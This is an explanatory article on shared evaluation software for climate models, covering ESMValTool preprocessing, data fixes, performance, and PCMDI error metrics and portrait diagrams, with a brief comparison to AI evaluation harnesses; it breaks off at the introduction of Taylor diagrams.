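# Community diagnostic packages for climate models, and their counterparts in AI evaluation

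## Why climate scientists built shared evaluation software

Community diagnostic packages for climate models are open-source programs that compare simulated climates with observed ones. Scientists from several institutions write each package, which computes the same statistics in the same way for every model. Two widely used examples are the Earth System Model Evaluation Tool (ESMValTool), led by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Britain's Met Office, and the PCMDI Metrics Package, named after the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Scientists built both because governments plan using results from some thirty modelling groups around the world, and for a long time each group mostly checked its own model by its own methods.

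### What a climate model produces, and what CMIP asks for

A climate model calculates how the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice change through time. It divides the globe into grid cells and, at each time step, uses the equations of motion and thermodynamics to calculate how air, water and energy pass between them. Cells once measured tens of degrees across. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) reports cells of around a quarter of a degree in recent models, which is about 28 kilometres at the equator. Models represent anything smaller than a cell, such as an individual cloud, with simplified formulas, and modelling centres choose different ones. Earth system models (ESMs) add processes such as the carbon cycle and are commonly called climate models too.

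The output is a very large set of numbers, with one value per variable for each grid cell and month, and often for each day or hour as well. A typical variable is near-surface air temperature, two metres above the ground, which is easy to check because weather stations also measure it.

Temperatures from two models are comparable only if both centres ran the same experiment. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which began in 1995 under the World Climate Research Programme, coordinates these shared experiments. Its first phase had one experiment and 21 models. *Systematic benchmarking of climate models* (Hassler, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 100 models, hundreds of experiments and over 15 petabytes of public output since then. Participating centres agree to run a small mandatory set of experiments, write the output in a common file format, and publish it through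 a distributed archive, the Earth System Grid Federation (ESGF).

The mandatory set is called DECK, for Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima (German for climate). It includes a control run with pre-industrial conditions, a run of the atmosphere alone above prescribed sea surface temperatures, and two idealised runs, one in which carbon dioxide jumps to four times its pre-industrial level and one in which it rises by 1% a year. The seventh phase, CMIP7, also has a recommended set, the Assessment Fast Track, which CMIP has timed to inform the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

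Scientists have no observations of a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide to compare directly with that run, but they can check the historical simulation, which CMIP6 required alongside the DECK, against measurements. For this simulation, the centres drive their models with the best available reconstructions of past changes in greenhouse gases, aerosols and land cover. A good model should then produce a climate that resembles the measured one.

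A model should resemble the real climate in its statistics, such as the average January, the usual size of the swings from year to year, and the long-term trend. Its warm and cold years will fall on different dates from the real ones, because the climate system is chaotic and the historical simulation does not start from observed weather. A model with a strong El Niño in 1995 and none in 1997 has therefore made no mistake. *Taking climate model evaluation to the next level* (Eyring, Cox and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where this distinction mattered. In the early 2000s the Earth's surface warmed more slowly than the CMIP5 models had simulated. Much of the gap came from a natural fluctuation in the tropical Pacific, of a kind that disappears when one averages over many simulations. A series of moderate volcanic eruptions, missing from the experiments, also contributed. Models that started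 from observed conditions shortly before the slowdown captured part of it.

The same paper describes a harder limit. Observations exist only for the past and present, so a model may do well on criteria that have little bearing on its projections. Agreement with observations therefore justifies only some confidence in a model.

### Diagnostics, metrics and scores

Climate scientists do not all use the same words for the parts of such a comparison. *Rapid Evaluation Framework for the CMIP7 Assessment Fast Track* (Hoffman, Hassler and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that suit the packages well, and air temperature can illustrate each one.

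A reference dataset is any dataset used as the standard of comparison. For temperature, it might be a gridded record from surface instruments or a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining a numerical model with observations. Hoffman and colleagues also count data from other models as reference data.

A diagnostic is a comparison of one or more model variables with a reference dataset, or with the same variables in other models. For example, the article that introduced the PCMDI Metrics Package opens with two world maps of average temperature for December to February, the upper from instrument records and the lower from the average of more than 20 CMIP models. Older papers use "diagnostic" more loosely, for almost any analysis of model behaviour, including a map that a scientist judges by eye.

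A metric is a single statistic within a diagnostic. A model that is 2°C too warm everywhere in the northern hemisphere and 2°C too cold everywhere in the southern has a bias, or average error, of zero. Its root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, is 2°C. Either number alone would be misleading, so a diagnostic often contains several metrics.

A score is a number from 0 to 1 derived from one or more metrics. Converting metrics to scores puts different quantities on one scale, so that errors in degrees and errors in millimetres of rain can appear in the same table. But somebody has to choose the conversion rule, and that choice affects the result.

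### Verification, evaluation and benchmarking

Hassler and colleagues also distinguish several activities that people often conflate in everyday speech. Verification checks whether the code correctly implements the physics its developers intended. A centre may monitor whether the simulated world conserves energy, or run a batch of short simulations after moving to a new supercomputer to test whether the distribution of results has shifted. These checks don't require observations, so a model can pass them all and still make every Siberian winter far too cold.

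Evaluation compares a simulation with one or more observational datasets, so it covers only the historical period and only what people have measured. It would reveal the cold winters. The authors place process validation between verification and evaluation. Process validation concerns how well the model represents particular real-world processes, and may or may not involve observations.

Benchmarking adds a standard fixed in advance, and often ends with a judgment of how good the simulation is. The standard may be a set of observations or other models. Developers evaluate whenever they add a new component, but benchmarking happens only once the whole model is running. For example, the authors ran the PCMDI Metrics Package on CMIP5 and CMIP6 models from the same institutions, for the years 1981 to 2005, and found that the newer models had smaller errors in most cases. They acknowledge that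 the definitions of evaluation and benchmarking overlap, and that other branches of atmospheric science use the words differently.

The developers of these packages insist that benchmarking "is not about ranking models". The order of the models changes with the metric and, strongly, with the observational dataset. Someone planning for Andean rainfall and someone studying Arctic sea ice may be right to pick different models. Still, a table of scores encourages readers to rank the models, even if its makers don't intend it to.

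### The trouble with in-house evaluation

Modelling centres evaluate their models during development and usually publish the results once the model is final. Hoffman and colleagues criticise this arrangement because the results come late and are scattered, and because the methods differ from centre to centre.

The delay hurts both model developers and the people who write assessment reports. Developers want to know about an error while they can still correct it. Peter Gleckler and colleagues, writing about the PCMDI Metrics Package in the magazine Eos in 2016, observed that published analyses often appear months or even years after the output, when most developers have already moved on to a newer version. Report writers have a fixed deadline, which is tight for CMIP7. EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026) shows that in mid-November 2026 some centres' output was in the archive and some was still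 on the way. CLIVAR, an international research programme on climate variability, has planned a three-day workshop for January 2027 to compare the new historical simulations with observations, hoping that papers will be published before the IPCC's deadline of 15 March.

Evaluation results are scattered across technical reports and journal articles, some behind paywalls, and IPCC reports include only some of the results. This is a nuisance mainly for outsiders. A water authority that wants to know how ten models simulate temperature in its region may have to look in ten places.

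Even then the results may not be comparable. If one centre measures its temperature error over 1980 to 2005 against a reanalysis, and another over 1990 to 2014 against station records, errors of 1.5°C and 1.8°C do not show which model is closer to reality. Hassler and colleagues note that many users outside the centres also compute their own benchmarking results for their own applications, which makes studies hard to compare.

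Scientists also wasted effort by frequently rewriting routines for well-established analyses, which Eyring, Gleckler and colleagues (2016) called "re-inventing the wheel" in *Towards improved and more routine Earth system model evaluation in CMIP*. By then the CMIP5 archive had more than 27,000 registered users. Checking each new model for errors by hand was becoming impractical. Between CMIP3 and CMIP5, the number of models had risen from 25 to 60, and the volume of data from about 36 terabytes to more than 2,000.

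Shared software directly solves only some of these problems. It removes differences in method if everyone runs the same version with the same settings, and it saves people from writing the same code twice. But results will still be late and scattered unless somebody promptly runs the software on all the models and puts the results in one place, which depends more on organisation and money than on programming. The Rapid Evaluation Framework (REF), built for CMIP7, is an attempt to do this.

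### How the packages came about

Statistics for comparing models with observations existed before the shared software. In 2001 Karl Taylor published a diagram that shows at a glance how closely the spatial patterns in many models match the observed pattern. In 2008 Gleckler, Taylor and Charles Doutriaux condensed the errors of many models in many variables into a single grid of coloured squares, now called a portrait diagram. It covered only the atmosphere at first. Other groups also published overall summaries of model performance that year. But these were research papers, and a centre with a new model still had to calculate the equivalent numbers itself.

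The PCMDI Metrics Package turned that line of work into a tool. The same three scientists and others described it in Eos in May 2016. The package combined analysis software with a collection of observations, a database of metrics already computed for the CMIP models, and documentation. The database mattered most to developers, because a centre with a local copy could see how a draft version of its model compared with other centres' models without waiting for outside researchers to publish. The Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton had already used the package to compare several configurations of its atmospheric model. Gleckler and colleagues cautioned that their tests of the seasonal cycle did not directly relate to the reliability of projections.

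Eyring, Righi and colleagues (2016) described a package meant to be broader in *ESMValTool (v1.0)*, published the same year. They came from DLR and many other institutions, including the Met Office, the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology and the Princeton laboratory. Gleckler was a co-author here too, so the two packages were never quite in competition. The first version of ESMValTool collected analyses already proven in peer-reviewed papers, on subjects from monsoons to ozone. Users chose among them with a text file, the forerunner of what ESMValTool now calls a recipe. This version could reproduce the figures in the model evaluation chapter of the IPCC's fifth report.

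Land scientists drew on a series of community workshops to develop a similar package, International Land Model Benchmarking (ILAMB), which Nathan Collier and colleagues described in 2018. It concentrates on the carbon cycle, vegetation and water, and an ocean version, IOMB, uses the same code. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) leads another package through its Model Diagnostics Task Force (MDTF). Its "process-oriented" diagnostics each target a specific physical process, to help show developers why a model goes wrong as well as where.

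| Package | Lead institutions | Scope | Language in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMValTool | DLR (Germany), Met Office (UK) | Broad: atmosphere, ocean, land, carbon cycle | Python core; diagnostics in Python, NCL and R |
| PCMDI Metrics Package | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (US) | Physical climate: averages, variability, extremes, clouds | Python |
| ILAMB | Oak Ridge National Laboratory (US) | Land carbon cycle, vegetation, water | Python and NCL |
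| IOMB | University of California, Irvine, and Oak Ridge (US) | Ocean physics and biogeochemistry | Later package; shares ILAMB's code |
| MDTF package | NOAA (US) | Individual physical processes in weather and climate models | Not in the 2016 list |

The institutions and scopes in the table come from Hassler and colleagues, and the languages from the 2016 list by Eyring, Gleckler and colleagues. NCL is a scripting language for climate data. Since 2016, Python has been emerging as the common choice for new tools. Hassler and colleagues catalogue 18 tools in all, some of them highly specialised, such as a Belgian package for sea ice. Publicly funded institutions lead all five packages in the table, four of them solely from the United States.

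Having several good packages did not make evaluation routine. In 2016, Eyring, Gleckler and colleagues announced that they planned to run ESMValTool and the PCMDI Metrics Package on CMIP6 output as soon as centres published it. They wanted to automate the well-established tests so that scientists would have more time for new ones, and did not expect this to replace exploratory research. In their 2019 paper, Eyring and colleagues called again for routine evaluation, arguing that models, outputs and observational datasets were multiplying faster than anyone could assess them ad hoc. CMIP6 never fully reached that goal, but the packages improved a great deal in the attempt.

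### The counterpart in AI

In artificial intelligence, the nearest equivalent is the evaluation harness, software that gives an AI model a set of tests in a fixed way and grades the answers. Each test, called a benchmark, is a set of questions or tasks with a grading rule. Climate scientists mostly speak of benchmarking as an activity. Like ESMValTool, a harness helps make results comparable, since two developers who word the questions or grade the answers differently can get different results from the same model. A climate package reads files that a centre has already published, but a harness normally has to run the AI model, or send questions to a company's server and collect the replies. A harness can also grade an arithmetic answer against an exactly known value, while a climate package has to compare models with inexact estimates of quantities such as the air temperature over the Southern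 Ocean in the winter of 1985.

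## Preparing output from different models for comparison

Output files from different modelling centres rarely match. One model may have grid cells 100 kilometres across and another 250. The records may cover different years, and sometimes a label in a file is wrong. Subtracting one dataset from another is then impossible or misleading. Preprocessing makes the datasets comparable before any diagnostic starts. ESMValTool is a good example because its developers have put nearly all of the preprocessing in one part of the software.

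### Common processing and diagnostic scripts

ESMValTool has had two parts since version 2.0. ESMValCore, a Python package, finds, corrects, checks and preprocesses the data, then saves the results. Diagnostic scripts then read the saved files, calculate metrics and draw plots.

*Earth System Model Evaluation Tool (ESMValTool) v2.0* (Righi, Andela and colleagues, 2020) explains that in the tool's first version, most of the regridding, masking and averaging took place inside individual diagnostic scripts. This made the tool slow and led to duplicated code and several versions of the same operation. Two diagnostics could therefore treat the same data differently without the user noticing.

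The division also suits the people who do the work. Experienced programmers maintain ESMValCore and hold it to strict coding standards. The standards for diagnostic scripts are looser, so as not to discourage scientists from contributing. Scientists may write these scripts in Python, NCL, R or Julia. ESMValCore therefore saves its results to disk instead of passing them in memory, using netCDF, the usual format for climate data, which all four languages can read.

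One drawback of common code is that a mistake in it affects every diagnostic that relies on it, although developers have to repair it only once. For example, ESMValCore's changelog lists a fix for a "severe bug" in the function that masks missing values.

### What a recipe contains

Users control all this with a recipe written in YAML, a plain text format that uses indentation to show structure. A recipe has four sections. The documentation section gives the recipe's purpose and authors. The datasets section lists the models and observations. The preprocessors section defines one or more named sets of processing steps. The diagnostics section lists the variables, the preprocessor to use for each, and the scripts to run afterwards.

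The recipe below, which omits the documentation section, prepares maps of average near-surface air temperature from 1985 to 2014. It covers a Canadian model (CanESM5), a German one (MPI-ESM1-2-HR) and ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

```yaml
datasets:
  - {dataset: CanESM5, project: CMIP6, exp: historical,
     ensemble: r1i1p1f1, grid: gn}
  - {dataset: MPI-ESM1-2-HR, project: CMIP6, exp: historical,
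     ensemble: r1i1p1f1, grid: gn}
  - {dataset: ERA5, project: native6, type: reanaly,
     version: v1, tier: 3}

preprocessors:
  thirty_year_map:
    regrid:
      target_grid: 3x3
      scheme: area_weighted
    climate_statistics:
      operator: mean
      period: full
    convert_units:
      units: degrees_C

diagnostics:
  temperature:
    variables:
      tas:
        mip: Amon
        timerange: '1985/2014'
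        preprocessor: thirty_year_map
    scripts: null
```

`tas` is CMIP's short name for near-surface air temperature, and `Amon` is its table of monthly atmospheric variables. The preprocessor puts each dataset on a 3° by 3° grid, averages it over the whole period and converts kelvin to degrees Celsius. ESMValTool's *An example recipe* (2023), written for a workshop, has the same three steps but uses a 1° grid and a different regridding scheme. Because `scripts` is set to `null`, ESMValTool stops after preprocessing. To get plots or a table of errors, a scientist would name a diagnostic script there.

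### The steps in order

ESMValCore takes these steps in a default order, whatever their order in the recipe. Its developers chose an order that loses as little information as possible, even where another would run faster. Users can change the order within limits. For example, they can average the output of several models only after regridding it.

**Finding the files.** ESMValCore turns each entry under `datasets` into a file path. The code `r1i1p1f1` in an entry identifies one of several runs that a centre made with the same model. Another run would have a slightly different 30-year mean because its natural fluctuations differ. ESMValTool has also supported CMIP7 data since version 2.14.0.

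CMIP prescribes variable names, units and coordinates in CMOR tables, named after the Climate Model Output Rewriter, a program that writes files in the required form. ESMValCore automatically corrects simple departures from these tables, such as by reversing a coordinate that runs the wrong way or shifting longitudes to the range 0 to 360. It sorts any remaining problems into four levels of severity. By default, a missing coordinate stops the run, while minor problems only produce a warning. Users can make the check stricter, or set it to `ignore` so that it never fails.

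According to ESMValTool's *Preprocessor functions*, ESMValCore corrects and then checks the metadata (the labels and coordinates), extracts the requested years, and then corrects and checks the numbers. Because the checks run on corrected data, a file can pass them even if the archived version would have failed.

**Selecting period and level.** All datasets should cover the same years. In a warming climate, even a perfect model averaged over 1985 to 2014 would look too cold beside observations from 1991 to 2020. Seasonal averages also need care, because if a dataset starts on 1 January, its first "December to February" average contains only January and February. For variables with a vertical dimension, ESMValCore can interpolate to a chosen height or air pressure. The user decides whether it may extrapolate beyond the last data point, though extrapolation often makes little physical sense.

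**Masking land or sea.** A study of land temperatures has to leave out the ocean. ESMValCore uses the model's own map of land and sea if there is one, and otherwise uses Natural Earth, a public set of coastlines. Coastlines differ between models, so "land" may cover slightly different areas in each.

**Regridding.** Two maps must be on the same grid before software can subtract one from the other cell by cell. ERA5 has a quarter-degree grid, so each 3° cell in the example covers about 144 ERA5 cells. The area-weighted scheme averages all of them in proportion to their overlap with the new cell. A linear scheme would interpolate between the four nearest points and leave out the other 140. The two schemes give nearly the same temperatures over open ocean, but could give noticeably different ones in the Alps.

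The choice of regridding method matters more when the data have gaps. With linear regridding, a new cell becomes missing if any of the points it draws on is missing, so gaps grow and small islands can vanish from a land map. Nearest-neighbour regridding, which copies the closest value, keeps the gaps roughly as they were. Righi and colleagues warn that regridding can introduce systematic errors and that no method suits every problem. Users must also choose the size of the new cells. Regridding CanESM5 from its cells of about 2.8° to 1° would produce a smoother map with no more information.

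**Masking missing values.** Observational records are often incomplete. If a record lacks most of Antarctica, its global average will be warmer than a model's for that reason alone. Once the datasets share a grid, ESMValCore can find the places where any dataset has more gaps than the user allows and blank out those places in all of them. The example doesn't need this step because ERA5 has no gaps.

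**Averaging.** The function in the recipe weights each month by its length, so February counts for 28 days out of 365, or 7.7%. The function for annual means weights all months equally, which gives February 8.3%. A 30-year mean can therefore differ slightly depending on whether the user computes annual means first. Averages over an area also need weights, because a 3° cell at 60° north covers about half as much ground as one at the equator. An unweighted global mean would give the cold polar regions too much influence. Users can turn the weights off, but ESMValTool's *Preprocessor* strongly advises against it.

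In the example, averaging reduces the 360 monthly values in each of a dataset's 7,200 cells to one. ESMValCore then saves a separate file for each model and for ERA5. With the `bias` step added, it would also subtract the ERA5 map from the two model maps.

### Correcting faulty files

Some faults are too specific for the automatic corrections. ESMValTool's *Fixing data* describes a file that gives its unit as 10⁻⁹ when the numbers are in 10⁻⁶, and a cloud-water variable that includes only liquid water although CMIP asks for liquid and ice together. ESMValCore handles such cases with fixes, short pieces of Python code that each apply to one model and often to one variable. A fix runs whenever someone loads the data, and it leaves the published file unchanged.

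Users often write fixes after their own recipe has failed. The documentation gives an invented example in which a centre has labelled the latitude of its "PERFECT-MODEL" as altitude. The user finds the mistake from the error message, writes a few lines that rename the coordinate, checks the model's other variables for the same fault, and submits the code for review. Real fixes can be just as small. The changelog that Safety republishes credits one contributor with adding a missing height to the maximum wind speed in high-resolution models from the Max Planck Institute.

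Faults like these are common. A database at CEDA, a British archive for environmental data, holds at least 10,000 records of proposed corrections to CMIP6 datasets. The number of separate faults must be much smaller, because each run of a model has its own record and the same mistake may recur in every run.

If evaluation software repairs a centre's files, the centre has less reason to repair them itself, and its results look as clean as those of a centre that took more care. People who open the same files with other software still encounter the fault. A fix may also introduce an error if the centre later republishes its data with the right numbers. ESMValCore stores fixes by project and model, so a fix that multiplies values by 1,000 could be applied to the corrected data too, unless it was written to allow for this.

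The force of this objection depends on the fault being fixed. Renaming a coordinate doesn't make a simulated climate any more realistic. The objection is more serious when a fix changes the numbers, for example by adding ice to the cloud water, because the software then evaluates data the centre never published.

ESMValTool's developers have made the corrections traceable. The code of every fix is public, reviewers check new ones, and each result comes with a provenance record. ESMValCore also writes the output of its checks and general corrections to a separate log. But someone looking at a finished plot would have to look all this up. Brunner describes a more direct safeguard in ETH Zurich's reprocessed CMIP6 archive, where the software writes the applied fixes and any open issues into each file's metadata. Users of AQUA, another evaluation tool, can turn the fixes off and look at the original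 data, as described in its *Fixer functionalities*.

Developers have also begun to separate the fixes from the evaluation software. The *fixer prototype* is a stand-alone package, with a plugin for CMIP7, that takes a dataset and returns a standardised version. Scientists who don't use ESMValTool could then use the same corrections.

It would be better still if centres corrected their own files. The EC-Earth modelling community wrote a tool to do this, and NSC's *Containerized cmorfixer for cmorfixing of affected CMIP6 data on tetralith* (2020) explains how to run it on a Swedish supercomputer. Stricter publication rules should help too. For CMIP6, CMIP planned to block files with certain faults but to leave most quality checks until after publication. For CMIP7, CMIP (2026) has made a compliance check part of the publication system and urges centres to test their files beforehand. A format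 check should catch a missing coordinate but is less likely to catch a valid unit attached to numbers in a different unit. ESMValTool's developers say this error can go unnoticed until a diagnostic gives strange results.

### Reading a model's native output

Many climate models don't write their output in CMIP's format. The centre converts it before publication, but converting every test run is too much trouble, so ESMValTool was awkward to use on a model still in development. *Evaluation of native Earth system model output with ESMValTool v2.6.0* (Schlund, Hassler and colleagues, 2023) describes how the fixes were extended to solve this. ESMValCore can now read and convert native output, the files that a centre's ordinary workflow produces.

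The work needed to prepare output for comparison varied a great deal among the first five models. ICON, a German model, already writes many variables in nearly the right form. For EMAC, a model of atmospheric chemistry, ESMValCore has to calculate many of them. For example, it adds large-scale precipitation, convective precipitation and snowfall to get total precipitation. EC-Earth3's usual workflow already includes a conversion, so its output needed only corrections. Support for the American model CESM2 was experimental and limited to surface variables. ESMValCore has since added support for ACCESS, an Australian model.

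The same method works for observations and reanalyses. The entry `native6` in the example recipe makes ESMValCore read ERA5 in its original form and rename its variables. A user can instead run a script once to make a converted copy, but ESMValTool's *CMORization* points out that converting on the fly avoids storing that copy.

ICON was harder in one respect, because its cells are triangles. ESMValTool's diagnostics are mostly written for a regular grid of latitudes and longitudes, so Schlund and colleagues tested the conversion on a simulation with triangles about 160 kilometres across. They regridded it to 2° cells with the nearest-neighbour scheme and compared the global mean temperatures, which were 287.14 K before and 287.16 K after. The agreement is reassuring, though errors in different places can cancel out in a global mean. Schlund and colleagues recommend this scheme only for a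 quick look at the results, and note that fractions, such as the share of a cell that sea ice covers, need special care. According to DLR's *Erdsystemmodellevaluierung*, the two versions of ESMValTool released in 2025 added a better regridding scheme that also handles such irregular meshes.

With native output, a centre can monitor a simulation while it is running and stop it early if something goes wrong, which saves computing time. It can also plot the results next to those of published CMIP6 models. Schlund and colleagues did this for temperatures over tropical land, but warned that the comparison wasn't fair because the models had different set-ups. For example, the EMAC run used different forcings from the others, and preprocessing can't correct for such differences in set-up.

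There is also no general solution for all models. *Data layer*, from NOAA's MDTF Diagnostics package, describes converting arbitrary native output as very difficult and mentions that other groups have called it a "holy grail". ESMValTool converts native output using code that people have written separately for each supported model.

### Coping with larger datasets

Preprocessing takes most of ESMValTool's computing time. Version 2.0 ran a standard recipe with identical results about three times as fast as its predecessor, and up to 33 times as fast when it carried out many tasks at once. But faster code alone doesn't help when a high-resolution model produces a single dataset too large for a computer's memory.

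The developers used Dask, a Python package that divides data into chunks. To find the highest temperature in a dataset, for instance, Dask finds the highest in each chunk and then the highest of those. Several processors can work on different chunks at the same time, and the computer never has to hold the whole dataset in memory. Dask's scheduler assigns the work, if necessary to more than one machine.

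Schlund, Andela and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced climate model evaluation with ESMValTool v2.11.0*, measured the improvement on a supercomputer at the German Climate Computing Centre. They compared version 2.11.0 with version 2.8.0, the last that couldn't use Dask's more advanced "distributed" scheduler. Each of the supercomputer's linked computers, or nodes, had 256 gigabytes of memory. The first test reproduced an IPCC figure of sea surface temperatures from 1850 to 2100, using 238 runs of 33 models. The second calculated average land temperatures for each month in three regions, using ten years of daily data from one model with cells of about 0.14°. The researchers ran every test twice and averaged the times.

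| Test | Version 2.8.0, one node | Version 2.11.0, one node | Version 2.11.0, two nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 models: 230 GB in 3,708 files | 3 hours 27 minutes | 2.3 times as fast | 3.0 times as fast |
| One high-resolution model: 35 GB in 11 files | 40 minutes | 23 times as fast | 44 times as fast |

Efficiency is the speed-up over the old version running on one node, divided by the number of nodes used. For the 33 models, it fell from 2.3 on one node to 1.5 on two, so the second node shortened the run but increased the total node-hours. For the single model, it only fell from 23 to 22.

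The difference comes from the number of files. ESMValCore has to open 3,708 files and read their labels largely one after another, and extra processors don't speed that up. By Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of the work can run in parallel, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/(1 − *p*). With 90% in parallel, the program can run at most ten times as fast, however many processors it has. This is a handicap for a tool whose main purpose is to compare many models.

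The speedup also varied widely between individual preprocessing steps. On monthly air temperatures from ten CMIP6 models, averaging over an area became 1.7 times as fast, regridding 2.4 times, and interpolating to chosen pressure levels 50 times. Most of these gains depended on the distributed scheduler. With the default scheduler, four of the five steps tested ran no faster than before, so a user who upgraded to version 2.11.0 without changing the configuration might have noticed little improvement.

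Schlund and colleagues also ran ESMValTool on a laptop, giving it 8 gigabytes of memory to process the 35 gigabytes of high-resolution data. The old version ran out of memory and failed, while the new one finished in under half an hour. This may be their most useful result for scientists without a supercomputer. They note that it matters especially in the Global South, where few researchers have access to large machines.

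## Turning model output into metrics and scores

After preprocessing, a model and a reference dataset have values for the same cells and months. A package then condenses thousands of differences into a few numbers that people can compare across models. The PCMDI Metrics Package reports most of these numbers as errors, in their own units or relative to other models. ILAMB converts errors into scores between 0 and 1 and averages the scores. Both approaches involve choices that can change which of two models looks better.

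### What the PCMDI Metrics Package reads and writes

The package mainly produces summary statistics about the physical climate. Lee, Gleckler and colleagues (2024) write in *Systematic and objective evaluation of Earth system models* that they don't intend it to cover the whole range of model diagnostics.

The package reads model output in CMIP's format, so other output usually needs converting first. The reference datasets come from obs4MIPs, a project that publishes observations in the same format. Most of the metrics apply to the historical simulation and the atmosphere-only run.

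| Family of metrics | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean climate | Seasonal and annual averages of rainfall, winds, radiation and other variables | Root mean square error over the tropics |
| El Niño | El Niño itself, its effects elsewhere, and the feedbacks behind it | How long events last |
| Extratropical modes of variability | Recurring patterns of air pressure and sea temperature outside the tropics | Strength of a pattern relative to observations |
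| Madden–Julian Oscillation | Tropical rain systems that travel east, with a cycle of 30 to 60 days | Ratio of eastward to westward movement |
| Monsoons | Timing of the rainy season in six regions | Error in the start of the season |
| Clouds | How clouds respond to warming | Distance from values that experts have agreed on |
| Precipitation | Variability from hours to years, intensity and extremes | Daily rainfall expected once in 20 years |

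The monsoon metrics separate the timing of the rain from its amount. The package averages rainfall over a region such as India for each of the year's 73 five-day periods, keeps a running total, and divides it by the total for the year, so a model with half the real rainfall could still have perfect timing. In most regions the monsoon starts when this fraction reaches 20% and ends when it reaches 80%. If the fraction reaches 20% in the 34th period in a model and in the 32nd in the observations, the simulated monsoon starts ten days late. CMIP5 models tended to start the summer rains too late over India, the Gulf of Guinea and South America, and too early in the Sahel and North America.

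For extremes, the package fits a statistical distribution to a model's heaviest daily rainfall and estimates the amount expected once in 20 years. It then compares this with an estimate from observations over land. Lee and colleagues report that an earlier study using this approach found no meaningful difference between CMIP5 and CMIP6 models at their standard resolutions. Regridding to larger cells before estimating the extremes, rather than after, makes them smaller because it averages a local downpour with the drier land around it.

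The El Niño metrics include the feedbacks between ocean and atmosphere because a model can produce realistic events for the wrong reasons. CMIP6 models have large errors in these feedbacks, and Lee and colleagues suspect that some errors cancel each other out. The cloud metrics are more directly relevant to projections. No model with poor present-day clouds responded realistically to warming, although some models with realistic present-day clouds did not either.

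The package writes its results, along with the versions of the code and data used, to files in JSON, a text format that stores labelled values. By default, the mean climate results cover the globe, the tropics and the rest of each hemisphere, with separate figures for land and ocean. Users can make their own plots from the numbers or look at PCMDI's interactive charts, where pointing at a model's result shows the underlying plot.

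### Root mean square error

Much of the mean climate family relies on root mean square error. Gleckler, Taylor and Doutriaux (2008), in *Performance metrics for climate models*, whose method the package still uses, define it as

E = √[ Σ *w*(*F* − *R*)² / Σ*w* ]

where *F* is the model's value, *R* is the reference value and *w* is a weight. The sum runs over every cell and all 12 months of an average year. The weight is proportional to the area of the cell and the length of the month.

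Suppose a model has only two bands of latitude. Its error is 1 K at the equator, where the weight is 1, and 4 K at 60° north, where a cell covers half the area and the weight is 0.5. The weighted sum of squares is 1 × 1² + 0.5 × 4² = 9. Dividing by the total weight of 1.5 gives 6, and the square root is 2.45 K. Without weights, the root-mean-square error would be √(17/2) = 2.92 K, which overstates the effect of the northern error.

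The northern band contributes eight-ninths of the sum even at half weight, because squaring makes large errors count for more. The mean absolute error, which the package also calculates, is only 2 K here.

The calculation so far ignores whether the model is too warm or too cold. One can recover some of this information by splitting the error into the bias and the centred error, which is what remains after subtracting the bias everywhere:

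E² = bias² + centred error²

If the model is too warm in both bands, its bias is 2 K and its centred error is 1.41 K. If it is 1 K too warm at the equator and 4 K too cold at 60°, its bias is −0.67 K and its centred error is 2.36 K. The root mean square error is 2.45 K in both cases, but the first model is mostly too warm, while the second exaggerates the temperature contrast between the equator and the north, which would also affect its winds and storms.

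Gleckler and colleagues included all 12 months because annual averages would have missed a large part of the error. The seasonal cycle accounted for more than a quarter of the mean square error for most of the variables they examined this way, and more than half for precipitation.

### Portrait diagrams

Errors in kelvin and errors in millimetres of rain a day cannot share a colour scale. Gleckler and colleagues therefore expressed each error relative to the median error of all the models for the same variable:

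relative error = (E − median) / median

They chose the median so that one very poor model would not shift the standard for the others. For five invented models, the calculation looks like this:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1.0 K | 1.2 K | 1.5 K | 1.8 K | 2.4 K |
| Relative error | −33% | −20% | 0 | +20% | +60% |

A portrait diagram shows these percentages as a grid of coloured squares, with models along one side and variables along the other. In the original version, blue meant a smaller error than the median and red a larger one. A diagonal divided each square to show results for two reference datasets. The PCMDI Metrics Package now often divides the squares by season instead. A reader can see at a glance that a model does well on winds and badly on clouds, or that several models from one centre share the same weaknesses.

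The diagram does not show how large the errors are. Model C has a neutral colour because its error is typical, but the colours would be the same if every model's error doubled. For a variable that all models simulate badly, a typical model is a poor one, and even a blue square may not indicate a good simulation.

The standard also changes when the set of models changes. If two new models with errors of 0.8 K and 0.9 K were added to the five, the median would fall to 1.2 K and Model C would go from 0 to +25% without any change to the model. The package can also show the size of the errors by drawing the same results as a parallel coordinate plot, which gives each variable its own vertical axis in its own units and marks every model on it.

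Gleckler and colleagues found that the average of all the models usually beat every individual model, partly because opposite errors cancel. If one model is 2 K too warm in a cell and another is 2 K too cold, their average is correct.

The models' ranking depended heavily on the variable. Models that simulated precipitation well also tended to simulate outgoing heat radiation well, with a correlation of 0.92 between the errors. But errors in sea level pressure were almost unrelated to errors in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, which has about half the atmosphere's mass below it. For more than 90% of pairs of variables, switching from one to the other changed a model's rank by an average of at least four places out of 24.

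Gleckler and colleagues also averaged the relative errors over all variables to get one number per model. They concluded that using such an index was scientifically unjustified, because weighting every variable equally was arbitrary and a good average could hide serious errors. PCMDI had held back earlier results of this kind for fear that people would read too much into them. The IPCC's third assessment report, from 2001, had also rejected the idea that one could objectively name the best model for projections.

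### Taylor diagrams

A model's rainfall map can differ from the observed one because the rain falls in the wrong places, or because the contrast between wet and dry places is too strong or too weak. Root mean square error combines both errors into one number. *Summarizing multiple aspects of model performance in a single diagram* (Taylor, 2001) introduced a diagram that shows them separately.

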